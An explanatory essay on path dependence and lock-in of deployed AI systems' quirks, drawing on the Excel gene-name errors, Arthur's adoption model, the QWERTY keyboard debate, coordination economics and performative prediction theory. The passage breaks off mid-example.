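# How the world adapts to deployed AI systems, and when that makes their quirks hard to correct

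## What does it mean for a quirk to be locked in by its surroundings?

Once people use an AI system regularly, they adjust to how it behaves, including behaviour nobody planned. Other drivers may learn that a robotaxi yields and pull out in front of it, and a programmer may write code that relies on the way one language model lays out its answers. Such adjustments can accumulate until fixing an oddity is more trouble for the system's builder than keeping it. Economists have studied a broader version of this pattern in older technologies. They call it path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. How often this happens with AI is an empirical question. A well-documented case from before modern AI shows what to look for.

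### Gene names and spreadsheets

Geneticists refer to genes by short symbols, such as SEPT2 or MARCH1. Microsoft Excel converts anything resembling a date, so it changes these symbols to 2-Sep and 1-Mar when a user types them in. Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues traced the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) after their own analysis software kept returning some gene names as "unknown". They counted at least 30 vulnerable names. A related conversion affected more than 2,000 laboratory identifiers such as 2310009E13, which Excel read as a number in scientific notation and changed to 2.31E+13. Excel gave no warning, and users could not recover the original text from the converted cell. Errors had already reached LocusLink, a carefully curated public database. Zeeberg and colleagues hoped that Microsoft would stop making the conversions by default.

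Microsoft did not change the default. Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened the supplementary Excel files of 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained corrupted names. In 166 of the 987 affected files, no other column let readers work out which gene a corrupted name referred to.

That paper drew a good deal of attention, but the errors remained common. In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. The higher figure does not show that the problem got worse, because the second screen covered far more journals and also caught names that had become five-digit numbers. (Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so SEPT2 can end up as 42615.) The yearly rate was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020,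 with no lasting dip after the publicity of 2016.

A user could avoid the conversion by formatting the column as text before entering data. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the symbols for human genes, at first tried to spread this advice. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee realized it could never reach everyone who lists genes in Excel, so it considered changing the symbols instead. Its first consultation with researchers who had published on these genes had "mixed results", and it held several more before changing the symbols during 2019. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge in August 2020 that about 27 genes had new names, and that the committee had never before rewritten its guidelines to counter a problem caused by software.

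| Old symbol | After conversion | New symbol |
|---|---|---|
| SEPT1 | 1-Sep | SEPTIN1 |
| MARCH1 | 1-Mar | MARCHF1 |
| MARC1 | 1-Mar | MTARC1 |
| DEC1 | 1-Dec | DELEC1 |

Microsoft eventually added a setting to Excel for Windows and Mac that lets users switch the conversion off, though not while a macro is running. Chirag Fifadra, a product manager on the Excel team, announced it in October 2023, after a trial that began the year before. The conversion stayed on by default. Microsoft warns on the feature's help page, *Set automatic data conversions*, that an entry such as JAN-1 may still turn into a date even with the conversion switched off.

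Neither change has cleaned up the literature. *Gene Updater*, a paper on a repair tool, examined files that a group of journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene symbols. The sample is small, and some of those files may well contain old symbols carried over from older data. The problem also remains in other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names, across 104 groups of organisms, that Excel would still convert.

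### Six terms

Suppose a company sells access to a language model that opens every answer with a line of pleasantries.

- A *deployed system* is an AI system in real use, whose behaviour other people and systems meet and can adjust to. The model becomes one when other firms' programs start sending it questions.
- A *quirk* is a regular feature of a system's behaviour that its task does not require and that its builder might later want to change. Here it is the opening line.
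- An *adaptation* is a change that people, software, institutions or physical surroundings make because of how a deployed system behaves. Programmers at the other firms write code that deletes the first line of every answer.
- A *correction* is a change to the system that removes or reduces a quirk, by update, retraining or replacement. The company retrains the model to begin with the answer itself.
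- The *correction cost* is the cost of changing the system plus the cost to everyone who must readjust. To the bill for retraining one has to add the work of every programmer whose code now deletes the first line of the real answer.
- *Lock-in* is a state in which a quirk persists, though a better behaviour is available, because adaptations have made correction too costly. The company hears from its customers and brings the pleasantries back for good.

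Excel is not an AI system, but the terms carry over to it without trouble.

### Causes inside the model and causes around it

A quirk can also survive because the builder does not know how to remove it. A language model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text and feedback, not from rules written line by line, so a builder who trains against one quirk may only weaken it or may make something else worse. This difficulty comes from the model itself and would exist even if the model had no users.

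One way to tell the two obstacles apart is to imagine that the builder could effortlessly remove the quirk and change nothing else in the system. If everyone would immediately be better off, the obstacle is inside the model. At least part of it is in the surroundings if programs would break and people would have to relearn what they knew. Both obstacles can keep the same quirk in place in an AI system, so a builder's failure to remove it is not, by itself, evidence for either one.

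The spreadsheet case shows fairly clearly that a quirk can persist even when programmers know how to remove it. Excel kept converting gene names to dates, but a rival program stopped. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found no way to switch date conversion off permanently in LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested a later version, it left gene names alone. Google Sheets changed in the opposite direction, preserving gene names in 2016 but turning them into dates in the later test.

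Dependence on a vendor is also different from a locked-in quirk. A customer may stay with a supplier because of a long contract, a discount, or data that is hard to export. The switching cost is what the customer would pay to leave. People often call this dependence "vendor lock-in", which can be confused with the lock-in of quirks, but removing every quirk would not make it easier for the customer to leave. Both problems occur when a vendor retires a model that customers' software relies on, because the customers lose the supply and the familiar behaviour at once.

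### Four conditions

A case counts as lock-in by the surroundings if all of the following hold:

1. The system has an identifiable quirk.
2. Someone changed something because of it.
3. That change is costly to undo.
4. That cost delayed or prevented a correction.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Many adaptations are expensive but don't affect the builder's decision, and a quirk may persist simply because nobody at the company cares about it. Evidence for this condition would be something like a fix that the builder withdrew after complaints, or a stated reason for not attempting one.

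The gene names meet the first condition, with a small proviso. Date conversion is useful to someone typing up invoices, so the quirk is only that Excel also applied it to gene symbols. It did so silently, and for many years users could not turn it off. The gene names clearly meet the second condition, since *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues) lists conversion to dates in Excel among the reasons for changing a symbol.

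They meet the third too, although the evidence concerns the renaming of genes in general and not these 27. Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020), in *Genenames.org*, the committee's account of its database, warn that changing the symbol for a disease gene could lead to a wrong diagnosis and treatment. In a report on clinical laboratories, Paxton (2021) describes how the geneticist Fei Yang tried to include the gene EFL1 in a cancer test and found that a supplier's system would not accept it, because the supplier still used the older symbol EFTUD1. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* describes a similar problem with analysis software. Within eight years of a gene chip's release in 2016, 3,253 of the 22,588 gene names on it had changed, and the software would not recognise the old ones. According to HGNC's *Minimising Changes* (2019), the committee tries to limit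 such problems by consulting researchers who have published on a gene before changing its symbol, and by listing the old symbol alongside the new one. Even so, a second renaming, back to SEPT1 and MARCH1, would be a nuisance.

But the case fails the fourth condition, because geneticists would have nothing to readjust if Microsoft dropped the conversion tomorrow. The name SEPTIN1 works just as well in a spreadsheet that doesn't turn text into dates, so their adaptation doesn't make the default harder to correct. The adaptation also came too late to explain why the default persisted, which had already lasted fifteen years after the first published complaint before the committee renamed any genes.

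Bruford suggested to The Verge a different reason the conversion stayed in place: gene lists are a minor use of Excel, and Microsoft had "very little incentive" to alter a feature on which so many other customers rely. Microsoft did not respond to The Verge's request for comment. If she is right, there may be real lock-in behind the famous case, created by ordinary users who have adapted to Excel and expect a typed date to become a date. That could explain why the conversion is still on by default. It does not explain why Microsoft took nearly two decades to add an off switch, because an optional setting doesn't affect users who ignore it. Indifference to a small group of customers seems at least as good an explanation for that delay.

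Excel does have a quirk that meets all four conditions. It wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, an error copied from Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet, so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Because Excel stores dates as a count of days, the nonexistent 29 February 1900 raises the number for every later date by one. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* acknowledges that a correction is technically possible and gives the company's reasons for not making it: almost all dates in existing worksheets would move back by a day, some formulas would give different results, and Excel would no longer agree with other programs about dates. According to Windows Central, the error is still in the Microsoft 365 version. Microsoft's account of its own motives is not proof, but it is about as direct as evidence for the fourth condition gets, and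 there is no comparable evidence for the gene names.

### When a quirk is worth keeping

The leap-year error seems to harm few people. The one harm Microsoft names from leaving it in is a wrong day of the week for dates before March 1900, and few people use those dates in spreadsheets. So a quirk can meet every condition for lock-in and still be the right thing to keep. The "better behaviour" in the definition is better for someone starting afresh, but it may not be better for existing users.

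Adapting to an imperfect tool also lets people get good use out of it. The new gene symbols protect researchers who have never heard of the Excel setting, including those who open a colleague's file on a machine where the default is still on.

Much of this depends on the quirk being regular. In a survey of clinic patients in Türkiye, *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, the spreadsheet software had turned 11 answers into dates. For example, a patient who ticked options 1, 3 and 4 appeared in the file as "1 March 2004". The software always applied the same rule, so the researchers could reverse it and recover all 11 answers, which matched the paper questionnaire. If the software had made fewer errors but made them at random, there would have been no rule to reverse. Even a regular rule can't always be reversed, though. The gene names MARC1 and MARCH1 both become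 1-Mar, so a reader can't identify the gene from the date alone.

The naming committee has come to a similar view of its own work. It used to hold that gene names should evolve with technology, but Bruford and colleagues write that the stability of symbols is now a key priority, especially for genes linked to disease. The committee will keep even an uninformative placeholder such as FAM20B if researchers have grown used to it. Stability matters in clinics because doctors get used to symbols too. One important leukaemia gene was called MLL for many years before the committee changed its symbol to KMT2A. Yang told Paxton that oncologists still prefer the old symbol, so her laboratory prints both on its reports.

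The imagined language model would put its customers in the same position. Their code deletes the first line of every answer, which works as long as that line is always the pleasantry. Suppose the company removes the pleasantry from nine answers in ten. By the company's own measure the model has improved a great deal, but the customers' programs now delete a line of real content from those nine answers. A programmer who notices can't fix this just by removing the deletion, because one answer in ten still opens with the pleasantry.

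## How can an early accident outlast better alternatives?

Excel copied its nonexistent leap day from Lotus 1-2-3 to stay compatible with it, and the error has outlived that program. In the 1980s two economists at Stanford, W. Brian Arthur and Paul David, tried to explain how a choice can last much longer than the reason for it. Arthur supplied a mathematical model, and David supplied a historical example, the typewriter keyboard, which has attracted far more argument than the model.

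### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out an early version of the model he published in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, and nobody owns either A or B. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person picks whichever benefits them more at the time and keeps it for good.

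A technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because experience in use leads to improvements. For someone who prefers B, the payoffs are:

- from A: *a* + *s* × (number who have adopted A)
- from B: *b* + *s* × (number who have adopted B)

Here *a* and *b* are this person's payoffs from A and B before anyone has adopted either, and *b* is larger. Each earlier adopter adds *s* to the payoff of the option they chose. This person abandons B once A's lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

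Suppose B is worth 10 to her and A is worth 6, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. The threshold is then 4/0.1, or 40.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | A's lead | Her payoff from A | Her payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 13 |

When A leads by exactly 40, she is indifferent. For simplicity, suppose that an indifferent person follows the majority. People who prefer A already choose it, so from then on every newcomer picks A and its lead keeps growing. If their preference for A is as strong as hers for B, every newcomer will likewise pick B once B leads by 40.

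Until one side reaches its threshold, all adopters follow their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, points out that the odds come from the gambler's ruin problem. From an even start, A and B each have a one-in-two chance of winning. If A happens to get 10 ahead, its chance rises to 50 in 80, or 62.5%, and at 30 ahead it is 87.5%. On average, it takes 1,600 adopters for one side to reach its threshold. The "accident" in this model is usually the accumulated effect of who happened to arrive when, and no single arrival decides the outcome.

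An observer who knew everyone's payoffs could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Arthur called the process non-ergodic, meaning that early chance events do not average out over time. He also showed why a late remedy has to be large. When A's lead has just reached 40, a subsidy of 1 for choosing B is enough to sway a person who prefers B. When the lead is 140, that person gets 10 more from choosing A, so a subsidy of 5 is too small, and the gap widens by 0.1 with each arrival.

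This result only holds if the benefits of popularity keep growing. If they stopped at 3 in this example, nobody would give up a preference worth 4, and both technologies would survive. Arthur noted this possibility, and also that some technologies get worse as they become more popular. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In those cases competing technologies share the market, and the effects of early accidents fade.

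Of Arthur's assumptions, the one that matters most for the quirks of AI systems is that nobody owns the technology. His adopters have no one to ask for a change, but a deployed AI model usually has a builder who can change it for everybody.

### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years trying to perfect a typewriter. Its type bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. They also hit the paper from underneath, so the typist discovered a jam only on lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

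QWERTY had only a small head start, with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States at the beginning of the 1880s. Inventors were already building typewriters without type bars, which did not need Sholes's QWERTY arrangement. Some of these used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

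David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the outset. He names three conditions that then locked the layout in:

- *Technical interrelatedness.* A typewriter is worth more to an office if it can hire people who know the keyboard, and the skill is worth more if offices have the machine.
- *Economies of scale.* Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout cheaper to use for the next person.
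- *Quasi-irreversibility.* A typist could not get back the time spent learning one layout, or cheaply learn another.

Meanwhile, rearranging the keys had become cheap for manufacturers, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Nearly all of the cost of correcting the layout would have come from retraining typists.

David needed separate evidence to show that QWERTY was a bad keyboard. He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments reported that retrained typists gained enough speed to cover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. David concluded that the industry had standardized too early on the wrong system.

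Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed this and judged QWERTY to be about as good as any alternative. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a retelling of their findings for the magazine *Reason*, the two economists describe getting the Navy report from a Dvorak advocacy group after several national libraries failed to produce it. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and improved by only 28%.

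The comparison was unfair because the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also learned from Earle Strong that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had apparently run the experiment himself. Strong was a professor who later tested the keyboards for the General Services Administration, which manages supplies for the US government.

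In a test Strong ran in the 1950s, ten government typists switching to the Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, just to get back to their old QWERTY speed. Strong then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

Later studies suggest that Dvorak may have a small advantage. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. If that figure held for ordinary typing, which is far from certain, a typist who lost 100 hours of work to relearning would need about 2,500 hours on the new keyboard to make up the lost time. Someone learning to type for the first time would not lose that time, and might reasonably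 prefer Dvorak if every office had one.

The argument over the keyboard has continued. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested stories about the layout's origins with probability theory and electronic searches, and sided with David and Arthur. In their 2009 experiments, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce the effect in a laboratory, but no market stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Laboratory subjects have not spent years learning a keyboard, however, so the experiments are better evidence about coordination than about habit.

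I would not rest a claim about AI on QWERTY's inferiority.

The Navy's ten-day figure was the only evidence of a large loss, and it is unreliable. This affects David's explanation of why typists and manufacturers converged on one layout much less, because the explanation would apply just as well to a good keyboard.

### Three degrees of path dependence

That distinction is the basis of a later paper. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people tend to run together:

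1. In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
2. In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
3. In *third-degree* path dependence, a better option was known and achievable, at the time or later, at a cost that the gain would have covered. People failed to take it anyway.

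Only the third involves an avoidable mistake by the market, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare. In an example they take from Arthur, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B. Everyone chooses A, although B improves faster and would be worth more once over thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on who knows these payoffs. If the adopters do, they can expect B to win and choose it from the start. If nobody does, the mistake is unavoidable. And if one firm knows and can buy the rights to B, it can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones.

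An early lead does not always protect a product that buyers like less. Sony's Betamax had the American videocassette market almost to itself for about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. VHS tapes ran longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the third degree is close to impossible by definition. If everyone knows of a change that would leave them better off, even after the cost of negotiating it, rational people would already have made it. David instead uses "lock-in" to mean a stable state, good or bad, that people will not leave without a push from outside. He adds that the cost of leaving is often itself a result of the earlier choice. An economist who counts that cost only as a reason to stay will overlook that a different choice at the beginning might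 have avoided it.

David's best example is the millennium bug, the risk that older software would misread the year 2000. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) cites an estimate of $300 billion for repairs. David counts at least part of that money as a deferred cost of earlier decisions. A test of efficiency applied as the deadline approached would miss this, because patching the old programs was sensible by then. He also rejects the demand that he prove a large loss in every case. Where an option's popularity attracts more users, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best option won, so he would put the burden of proof on those who say it did.

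That last argument shows less than David wants it to. Without a presumption that the market chose well, we don't yet know whether it chose badly in a particular case, and a claim of waste still needs evidence. His point about timing is stronger, and it applies to AI systems. A quirk that nobody could have noticed before release is a second-degree problem at worst. If the builder's tests had revealed the quirk and it had been worth fixing then, the harm it causes later looks like third-degree path dependence.

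### Waiting for someone else to move

People can also remain in a state that all of them would like to leave. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) models how this happens when an industry has an old standard and a better one becomes available. In the model, firms with incomplete information can get trapped in the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess inertia*. This does not happen when firms have identical preferences and complete information.

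For example, two firms might each earn 10 if both use the old standard and 12 if both use the new one, while a firm that switches alone earns only 5. If the first firm knows that the second will follow, it switches. If it thinks the second will follow with probability *p*, it expects to earn 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by switching, which is more than 10 only when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If each firm puts the other's chance of following at 60%, both will keep the old standard even though both want the new one.

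Talking to each other can help firms coordinate, though Farrell and Saloner treat it as only a partial solution. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list other ways for an industry to coordinate, including setting standards by committee, following a leader, and using converters that let people on different standards work together.

The keyboard offers a rough test of how much coordination matters. Computer users can change layouts in software without waiting for anyone else, yet Reason's article points out that few have chosen Dvorak. That suggests the benefit is small compared with the effort of switching. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) adds that the one-time effort of relearning may be a smaller obstacle than the recurring inconvenience of using borrowed or shared computers.

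Markets can also switch too readily. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that the first people to switch bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, which slows change. But people who stay on the old standard lose out when others leave, and those leaving need not consider that loss. The result can be *excess momentum*, a switch that harms the people left behind more than it benefits the others. An AI developer can cause something similar on its own by replacing the old version of a model for everyone. This removes the problem of who goes first, but it can also impose a change that users would have been right to refuse.

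### When does a correction stop paying?

The language model that opens every answer with pleasantries can show how these pieces fit together. Suppose that removing the opening line would win the company one large contract worth $1,000,000, that retraining costs $50,000, and that each customer whose code deletes the first line would spend $200 on changing it. With *n* such customers, the net gain to everyone from the correction is:

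1,000,000 − 50,000 − 200*n*

This falls to zero at 950,000/200, or 4,750 customers. On these assumptions, the correction is worth making before that point, and lock-in comes only from waiting until the adaptations have made it too expensive.

This result depends on the benefit staying fixed while the cost grows. With most quirks, the total annoyance grows in proportion to the number of people who encounter them, so the benefit of a correction grows too. Suppose there is no special contract and shorter answers are worth $250 to each customer. The net gain is now 250*n* − 50,000 − 200*n*, or 50*n* − 50,000. The correction breaks even at 1,000 customers and becomes more worthwhile with each additional one. If shorter answers were worth only $150 to each customer, the correction would lose money at any number of customers. In both cases, adding customers never turns a worthwhile correction into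 a bad one.

Growth can still do so if the cost *per customer* rises. This might happen when customers build on one another's software, so each has more connections to check. The last column of the table shows the effect when each customer's cost is $200 plus one cent for every adapted customer.

| Adapted customers | Net gain: fixed benefit of $1,000,000 | Net gain: benefit of $250 each | Net gain: $250 each, rising cost |
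|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $750,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 2,500 | $450,000 | $75,000 | $12,500 |
| 4,750 | $0 | $187,500 | −$38,125 |
| 10,000 | −$1,050,000 | $450,000 | −$550,000 |

If the cost per customer rises as the number of customers grows, the correction is worthwhile only between about 1,400 and 3,600 customers. Below that range there are too few customers to justify the retraining, and above it they are too entangled. The builder therefore has a limited period to act and may not recognize it at the time. The cost per customer can also fall, for instance if one customer writes a fix that the rest can copy, and then the period need not end.

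Failure to coordinate can also cause lock-in. Suppose the company offers the corrected model as an option, and customers who exchange data need to use the same version. Each customer might gain $50 if they all switched, yet still wait for the others, as the two firms did.

Third, the costs and benefits may fall on different people. With 5,000 customers and a benefit of $250 for each, the correction is worth $1,250,000 and costs $1,050,000 in total, so it should go ahead. But suppose the benefit goes to the people who read the answers, while the company's paying customers have to spend $1,000,000 rewriting their code. The company then has to pay $50,000 for retraining and deal with its customers' complaints, and it gains nothing unless the readers can somehow pay for the change. If Elspeth Bruford is right about Microsoft's incentives, geneticists were in much the same position as those readers.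 The reverse can also happen. A company that saves money by shortening its answers may make the change even if it costs customers more than the company saves.

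## What happens when a model is retrained on a world it has changed?

Builders often retrain a whole model from time to time on recent data and hope that old faults disappear, rather than removing one quirk on purpose, as the company with the chatty language model was considering. But people were using the earlier version while those data were collected, so the data partly reflect that version. If a video platform's model overrates videos with bright thumbnails, the platform shows them more prominently, viewers watch more of them, and the next model learns from those viewing figures. Over several rounds of retraining, the overrating might fade or it might sustain itself.

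Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, deals with this question. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to philosophers' term for sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one.

### The data a model produces

Textbook machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the source of its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people are using the model with those parameters. The rule that assigns a data distribution to each possible model is the *distribution map*. Four more definitions build on it:

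- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ). The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example z.
- *Repeated risk minimisation* is an idealised form of retraining. The builder deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys them and starts again.
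- A *performatively stable* model is one that retraining returns unchanged, because no other model does better on the data it produces.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A builder can check stability with data from one deployed model, but to find the optimum, the builder has to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

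People's responses to a prediction can make it more accurate or less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions, like those of the video platform, from self-negating ones. A navigation app makes a self-negating prediction if it sends so many drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest that the road becomes slow.

### A stable model need not be the best

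Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose red coins naturally land heads 70% of the time and blue coins 30%. A model forecasts 50% plus θ for red coins and 50% minus θ for blue ones. This forecast raises the red coins' chance of heads by a fifth of θ and lowers the blue coins' chance by the same amount. If θ is 20 percentage points, red coins land heads 74% of the time.

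A builder who keeps retraining moves θ from 20 points to 24, then to 24.8, and eventually to 25. The model then forecasts 75% for red coins, and 75% of them land heads. It is stable, and nobody could find a fault in it from the data. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

A model with θ at 33.3 points has a slightly lower error, 0.1833, although its forecasts are wrong. It gives red coins an 83.3% chance of heads, but only 76.7% land heads. Its error is lower because exaggerated forecasts make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In general, if the natural lean is μ and the share that carries over is ε, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The two are close when ε is small.

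With other numbers, retraining gives a worse result. Suppose the coins have no natural lean, four fifths of θ carries over, and θ can lie anywhere between −50 and +50 points. Retraining shrinks θ by a fifth each round until the model forecasts 50% for every coin, and every coin then lands heads half the time. These forecasts match the true probabilities, but their average error of 0.25 is the highest possible in this example. A model that forecast 100% for red coins and 0% for blue ones would make them land heads 90% and 10% of the time, with an average error of only 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describe worst cases of this kind, where the stable model has the highest performative risk.

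"Optimal" here refers only to prediction accuracy. A platform that nudged all its viewers towards the same few videos would find them easier to predict, but the viewers might not consider the change an improvement.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum, so a large γ means the data firmly determine the best model. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. In words, people's response to the model has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the next model.

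The proof compares two starting models. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model.

Retraining can go on forever if the response is too strong or too abrupt. Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a back road is clear. If the forecast is 50% or more, every driver takes the road and jams it. If it is lower, nobody does, and the road stays clear. A forecast of 0 therefore produces a clear road, retraining on that result gives a forecast of 1, and the forecast of 1 produces a jam. The app alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles, because no stable forecast exists. (This is a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues.)

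### How fast does a quirk fade?

The 2020 theorem covers only weak responses. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. The main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Hardt assumes that the average watching time in round t is

m = αf* + βf(t)

Here f(t) is the model's current prediction. The *stable signal* f* is something about the video that the model does not affect, such as its quality, and α is the strength of that signal. The feedback β is the extra watching that each extra minute of prediction causes. (It has nothing to do with the smoothness β in the 2020 theorem.)

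The builder then fits a new model to these watching times, with a penalty δ that discourages large predictions. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation. For each video, the builder chooses the prediction *a* that minimises

(*a* − m)² + δ*a*²

The slope of this expression is 2(*a* − m) + 2δ*a*, which is zero when *a* = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives Hardt's recursion:

f(t+1) = [αf* + βf(t)]/(1 + δ)

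Suppose two platforms differ only in their first model, and one platform's model overrates videos with bright thumbnails by 10 minutes. The signal αf* is the same on both platforms, so it cancels when we subtract one recursion from the other. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the two models by β/(1 + δ).

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Multiplier | Gap after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
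|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 11 | 16.1 | 25.9 |

In the first three rows, the quirk fades even though viewers respond to it in every round, so feedback alone does not amount to lock-in. Hardt shows that the starting model's influence also fades when the feedback changes from round to round, as long as the multiplier stays below some fixed number under 1. In Arthur's adoption model, by contrast, people keep whatever they first chose, so an early lead never wears off.

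How long this takes depends on how often the builder retrains. A platform that retrains every night gets through five rounds in a week, while a company that releases a new model twice a year needs two and a half years, which gives people plenty of time to build things around the quirk. With feedback of 0.9 and no penalty, more than half of the quirk remains after the five rounds.

When the process settles, the predictions equal αf*/(1 + δ − β). Hardt gives the example of a click that is 90% due to the platform's ranking and 10% due to quality. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty (δ = 0), the predictions settle exactly at f*. With a penalty of 0.5, they settle at a sixth of f*. Every prediction is then too small by the same factor, so the videos are still in the right order. This is why Hardt describes retraining as recovering the direction of the signal but not its size.

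When feedback is exactly 1, the gap stays at 10, but the predictions grow without limit because the signal adds the same amount every round. If it adds 4 minutes, the predictions have risen by 200 after 50 rounds, and a gap of 10 hardly affects the ranking. When feedback is above 1, the quirk and the signal grow at the same rate. With feedback of 1.1, a signal of 4, and a first prediction of 10 from the model with the quirk and 0 from the other, the model with the quirk ends up rating the video 25% higher, however long the builder keeps retraining. A larger penalty would prevent this, and so would rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment.

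Retraining can also produce a lasting distortion that doesn't depend on the first model. Suppose two videos both have a signal of 6, but one appears on a page where prominence matters more, so its feedback is 0.8 while the other's is 0.5. With no penalty, their predictions settle at 30 and 12. A builder who started from scratch would get the same two numbers, so the distortion is not path dependent.

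### When the first model decides the outcome

Repeated retraining has at most one resting point in some cases, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general there can be several. The starting model can then have a permanent effect.

Take a language model that writes dates either day first or month first. Let f run from −1 (always day first) to +1 (always month first), with 0 for an even mix. Suppose users copy whichever order they see more often, so that a slight majority in the model's output becomes a larger majority in the text that trains its successor. A simple equation for this is

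f(t+1) = tanh(2f(t))

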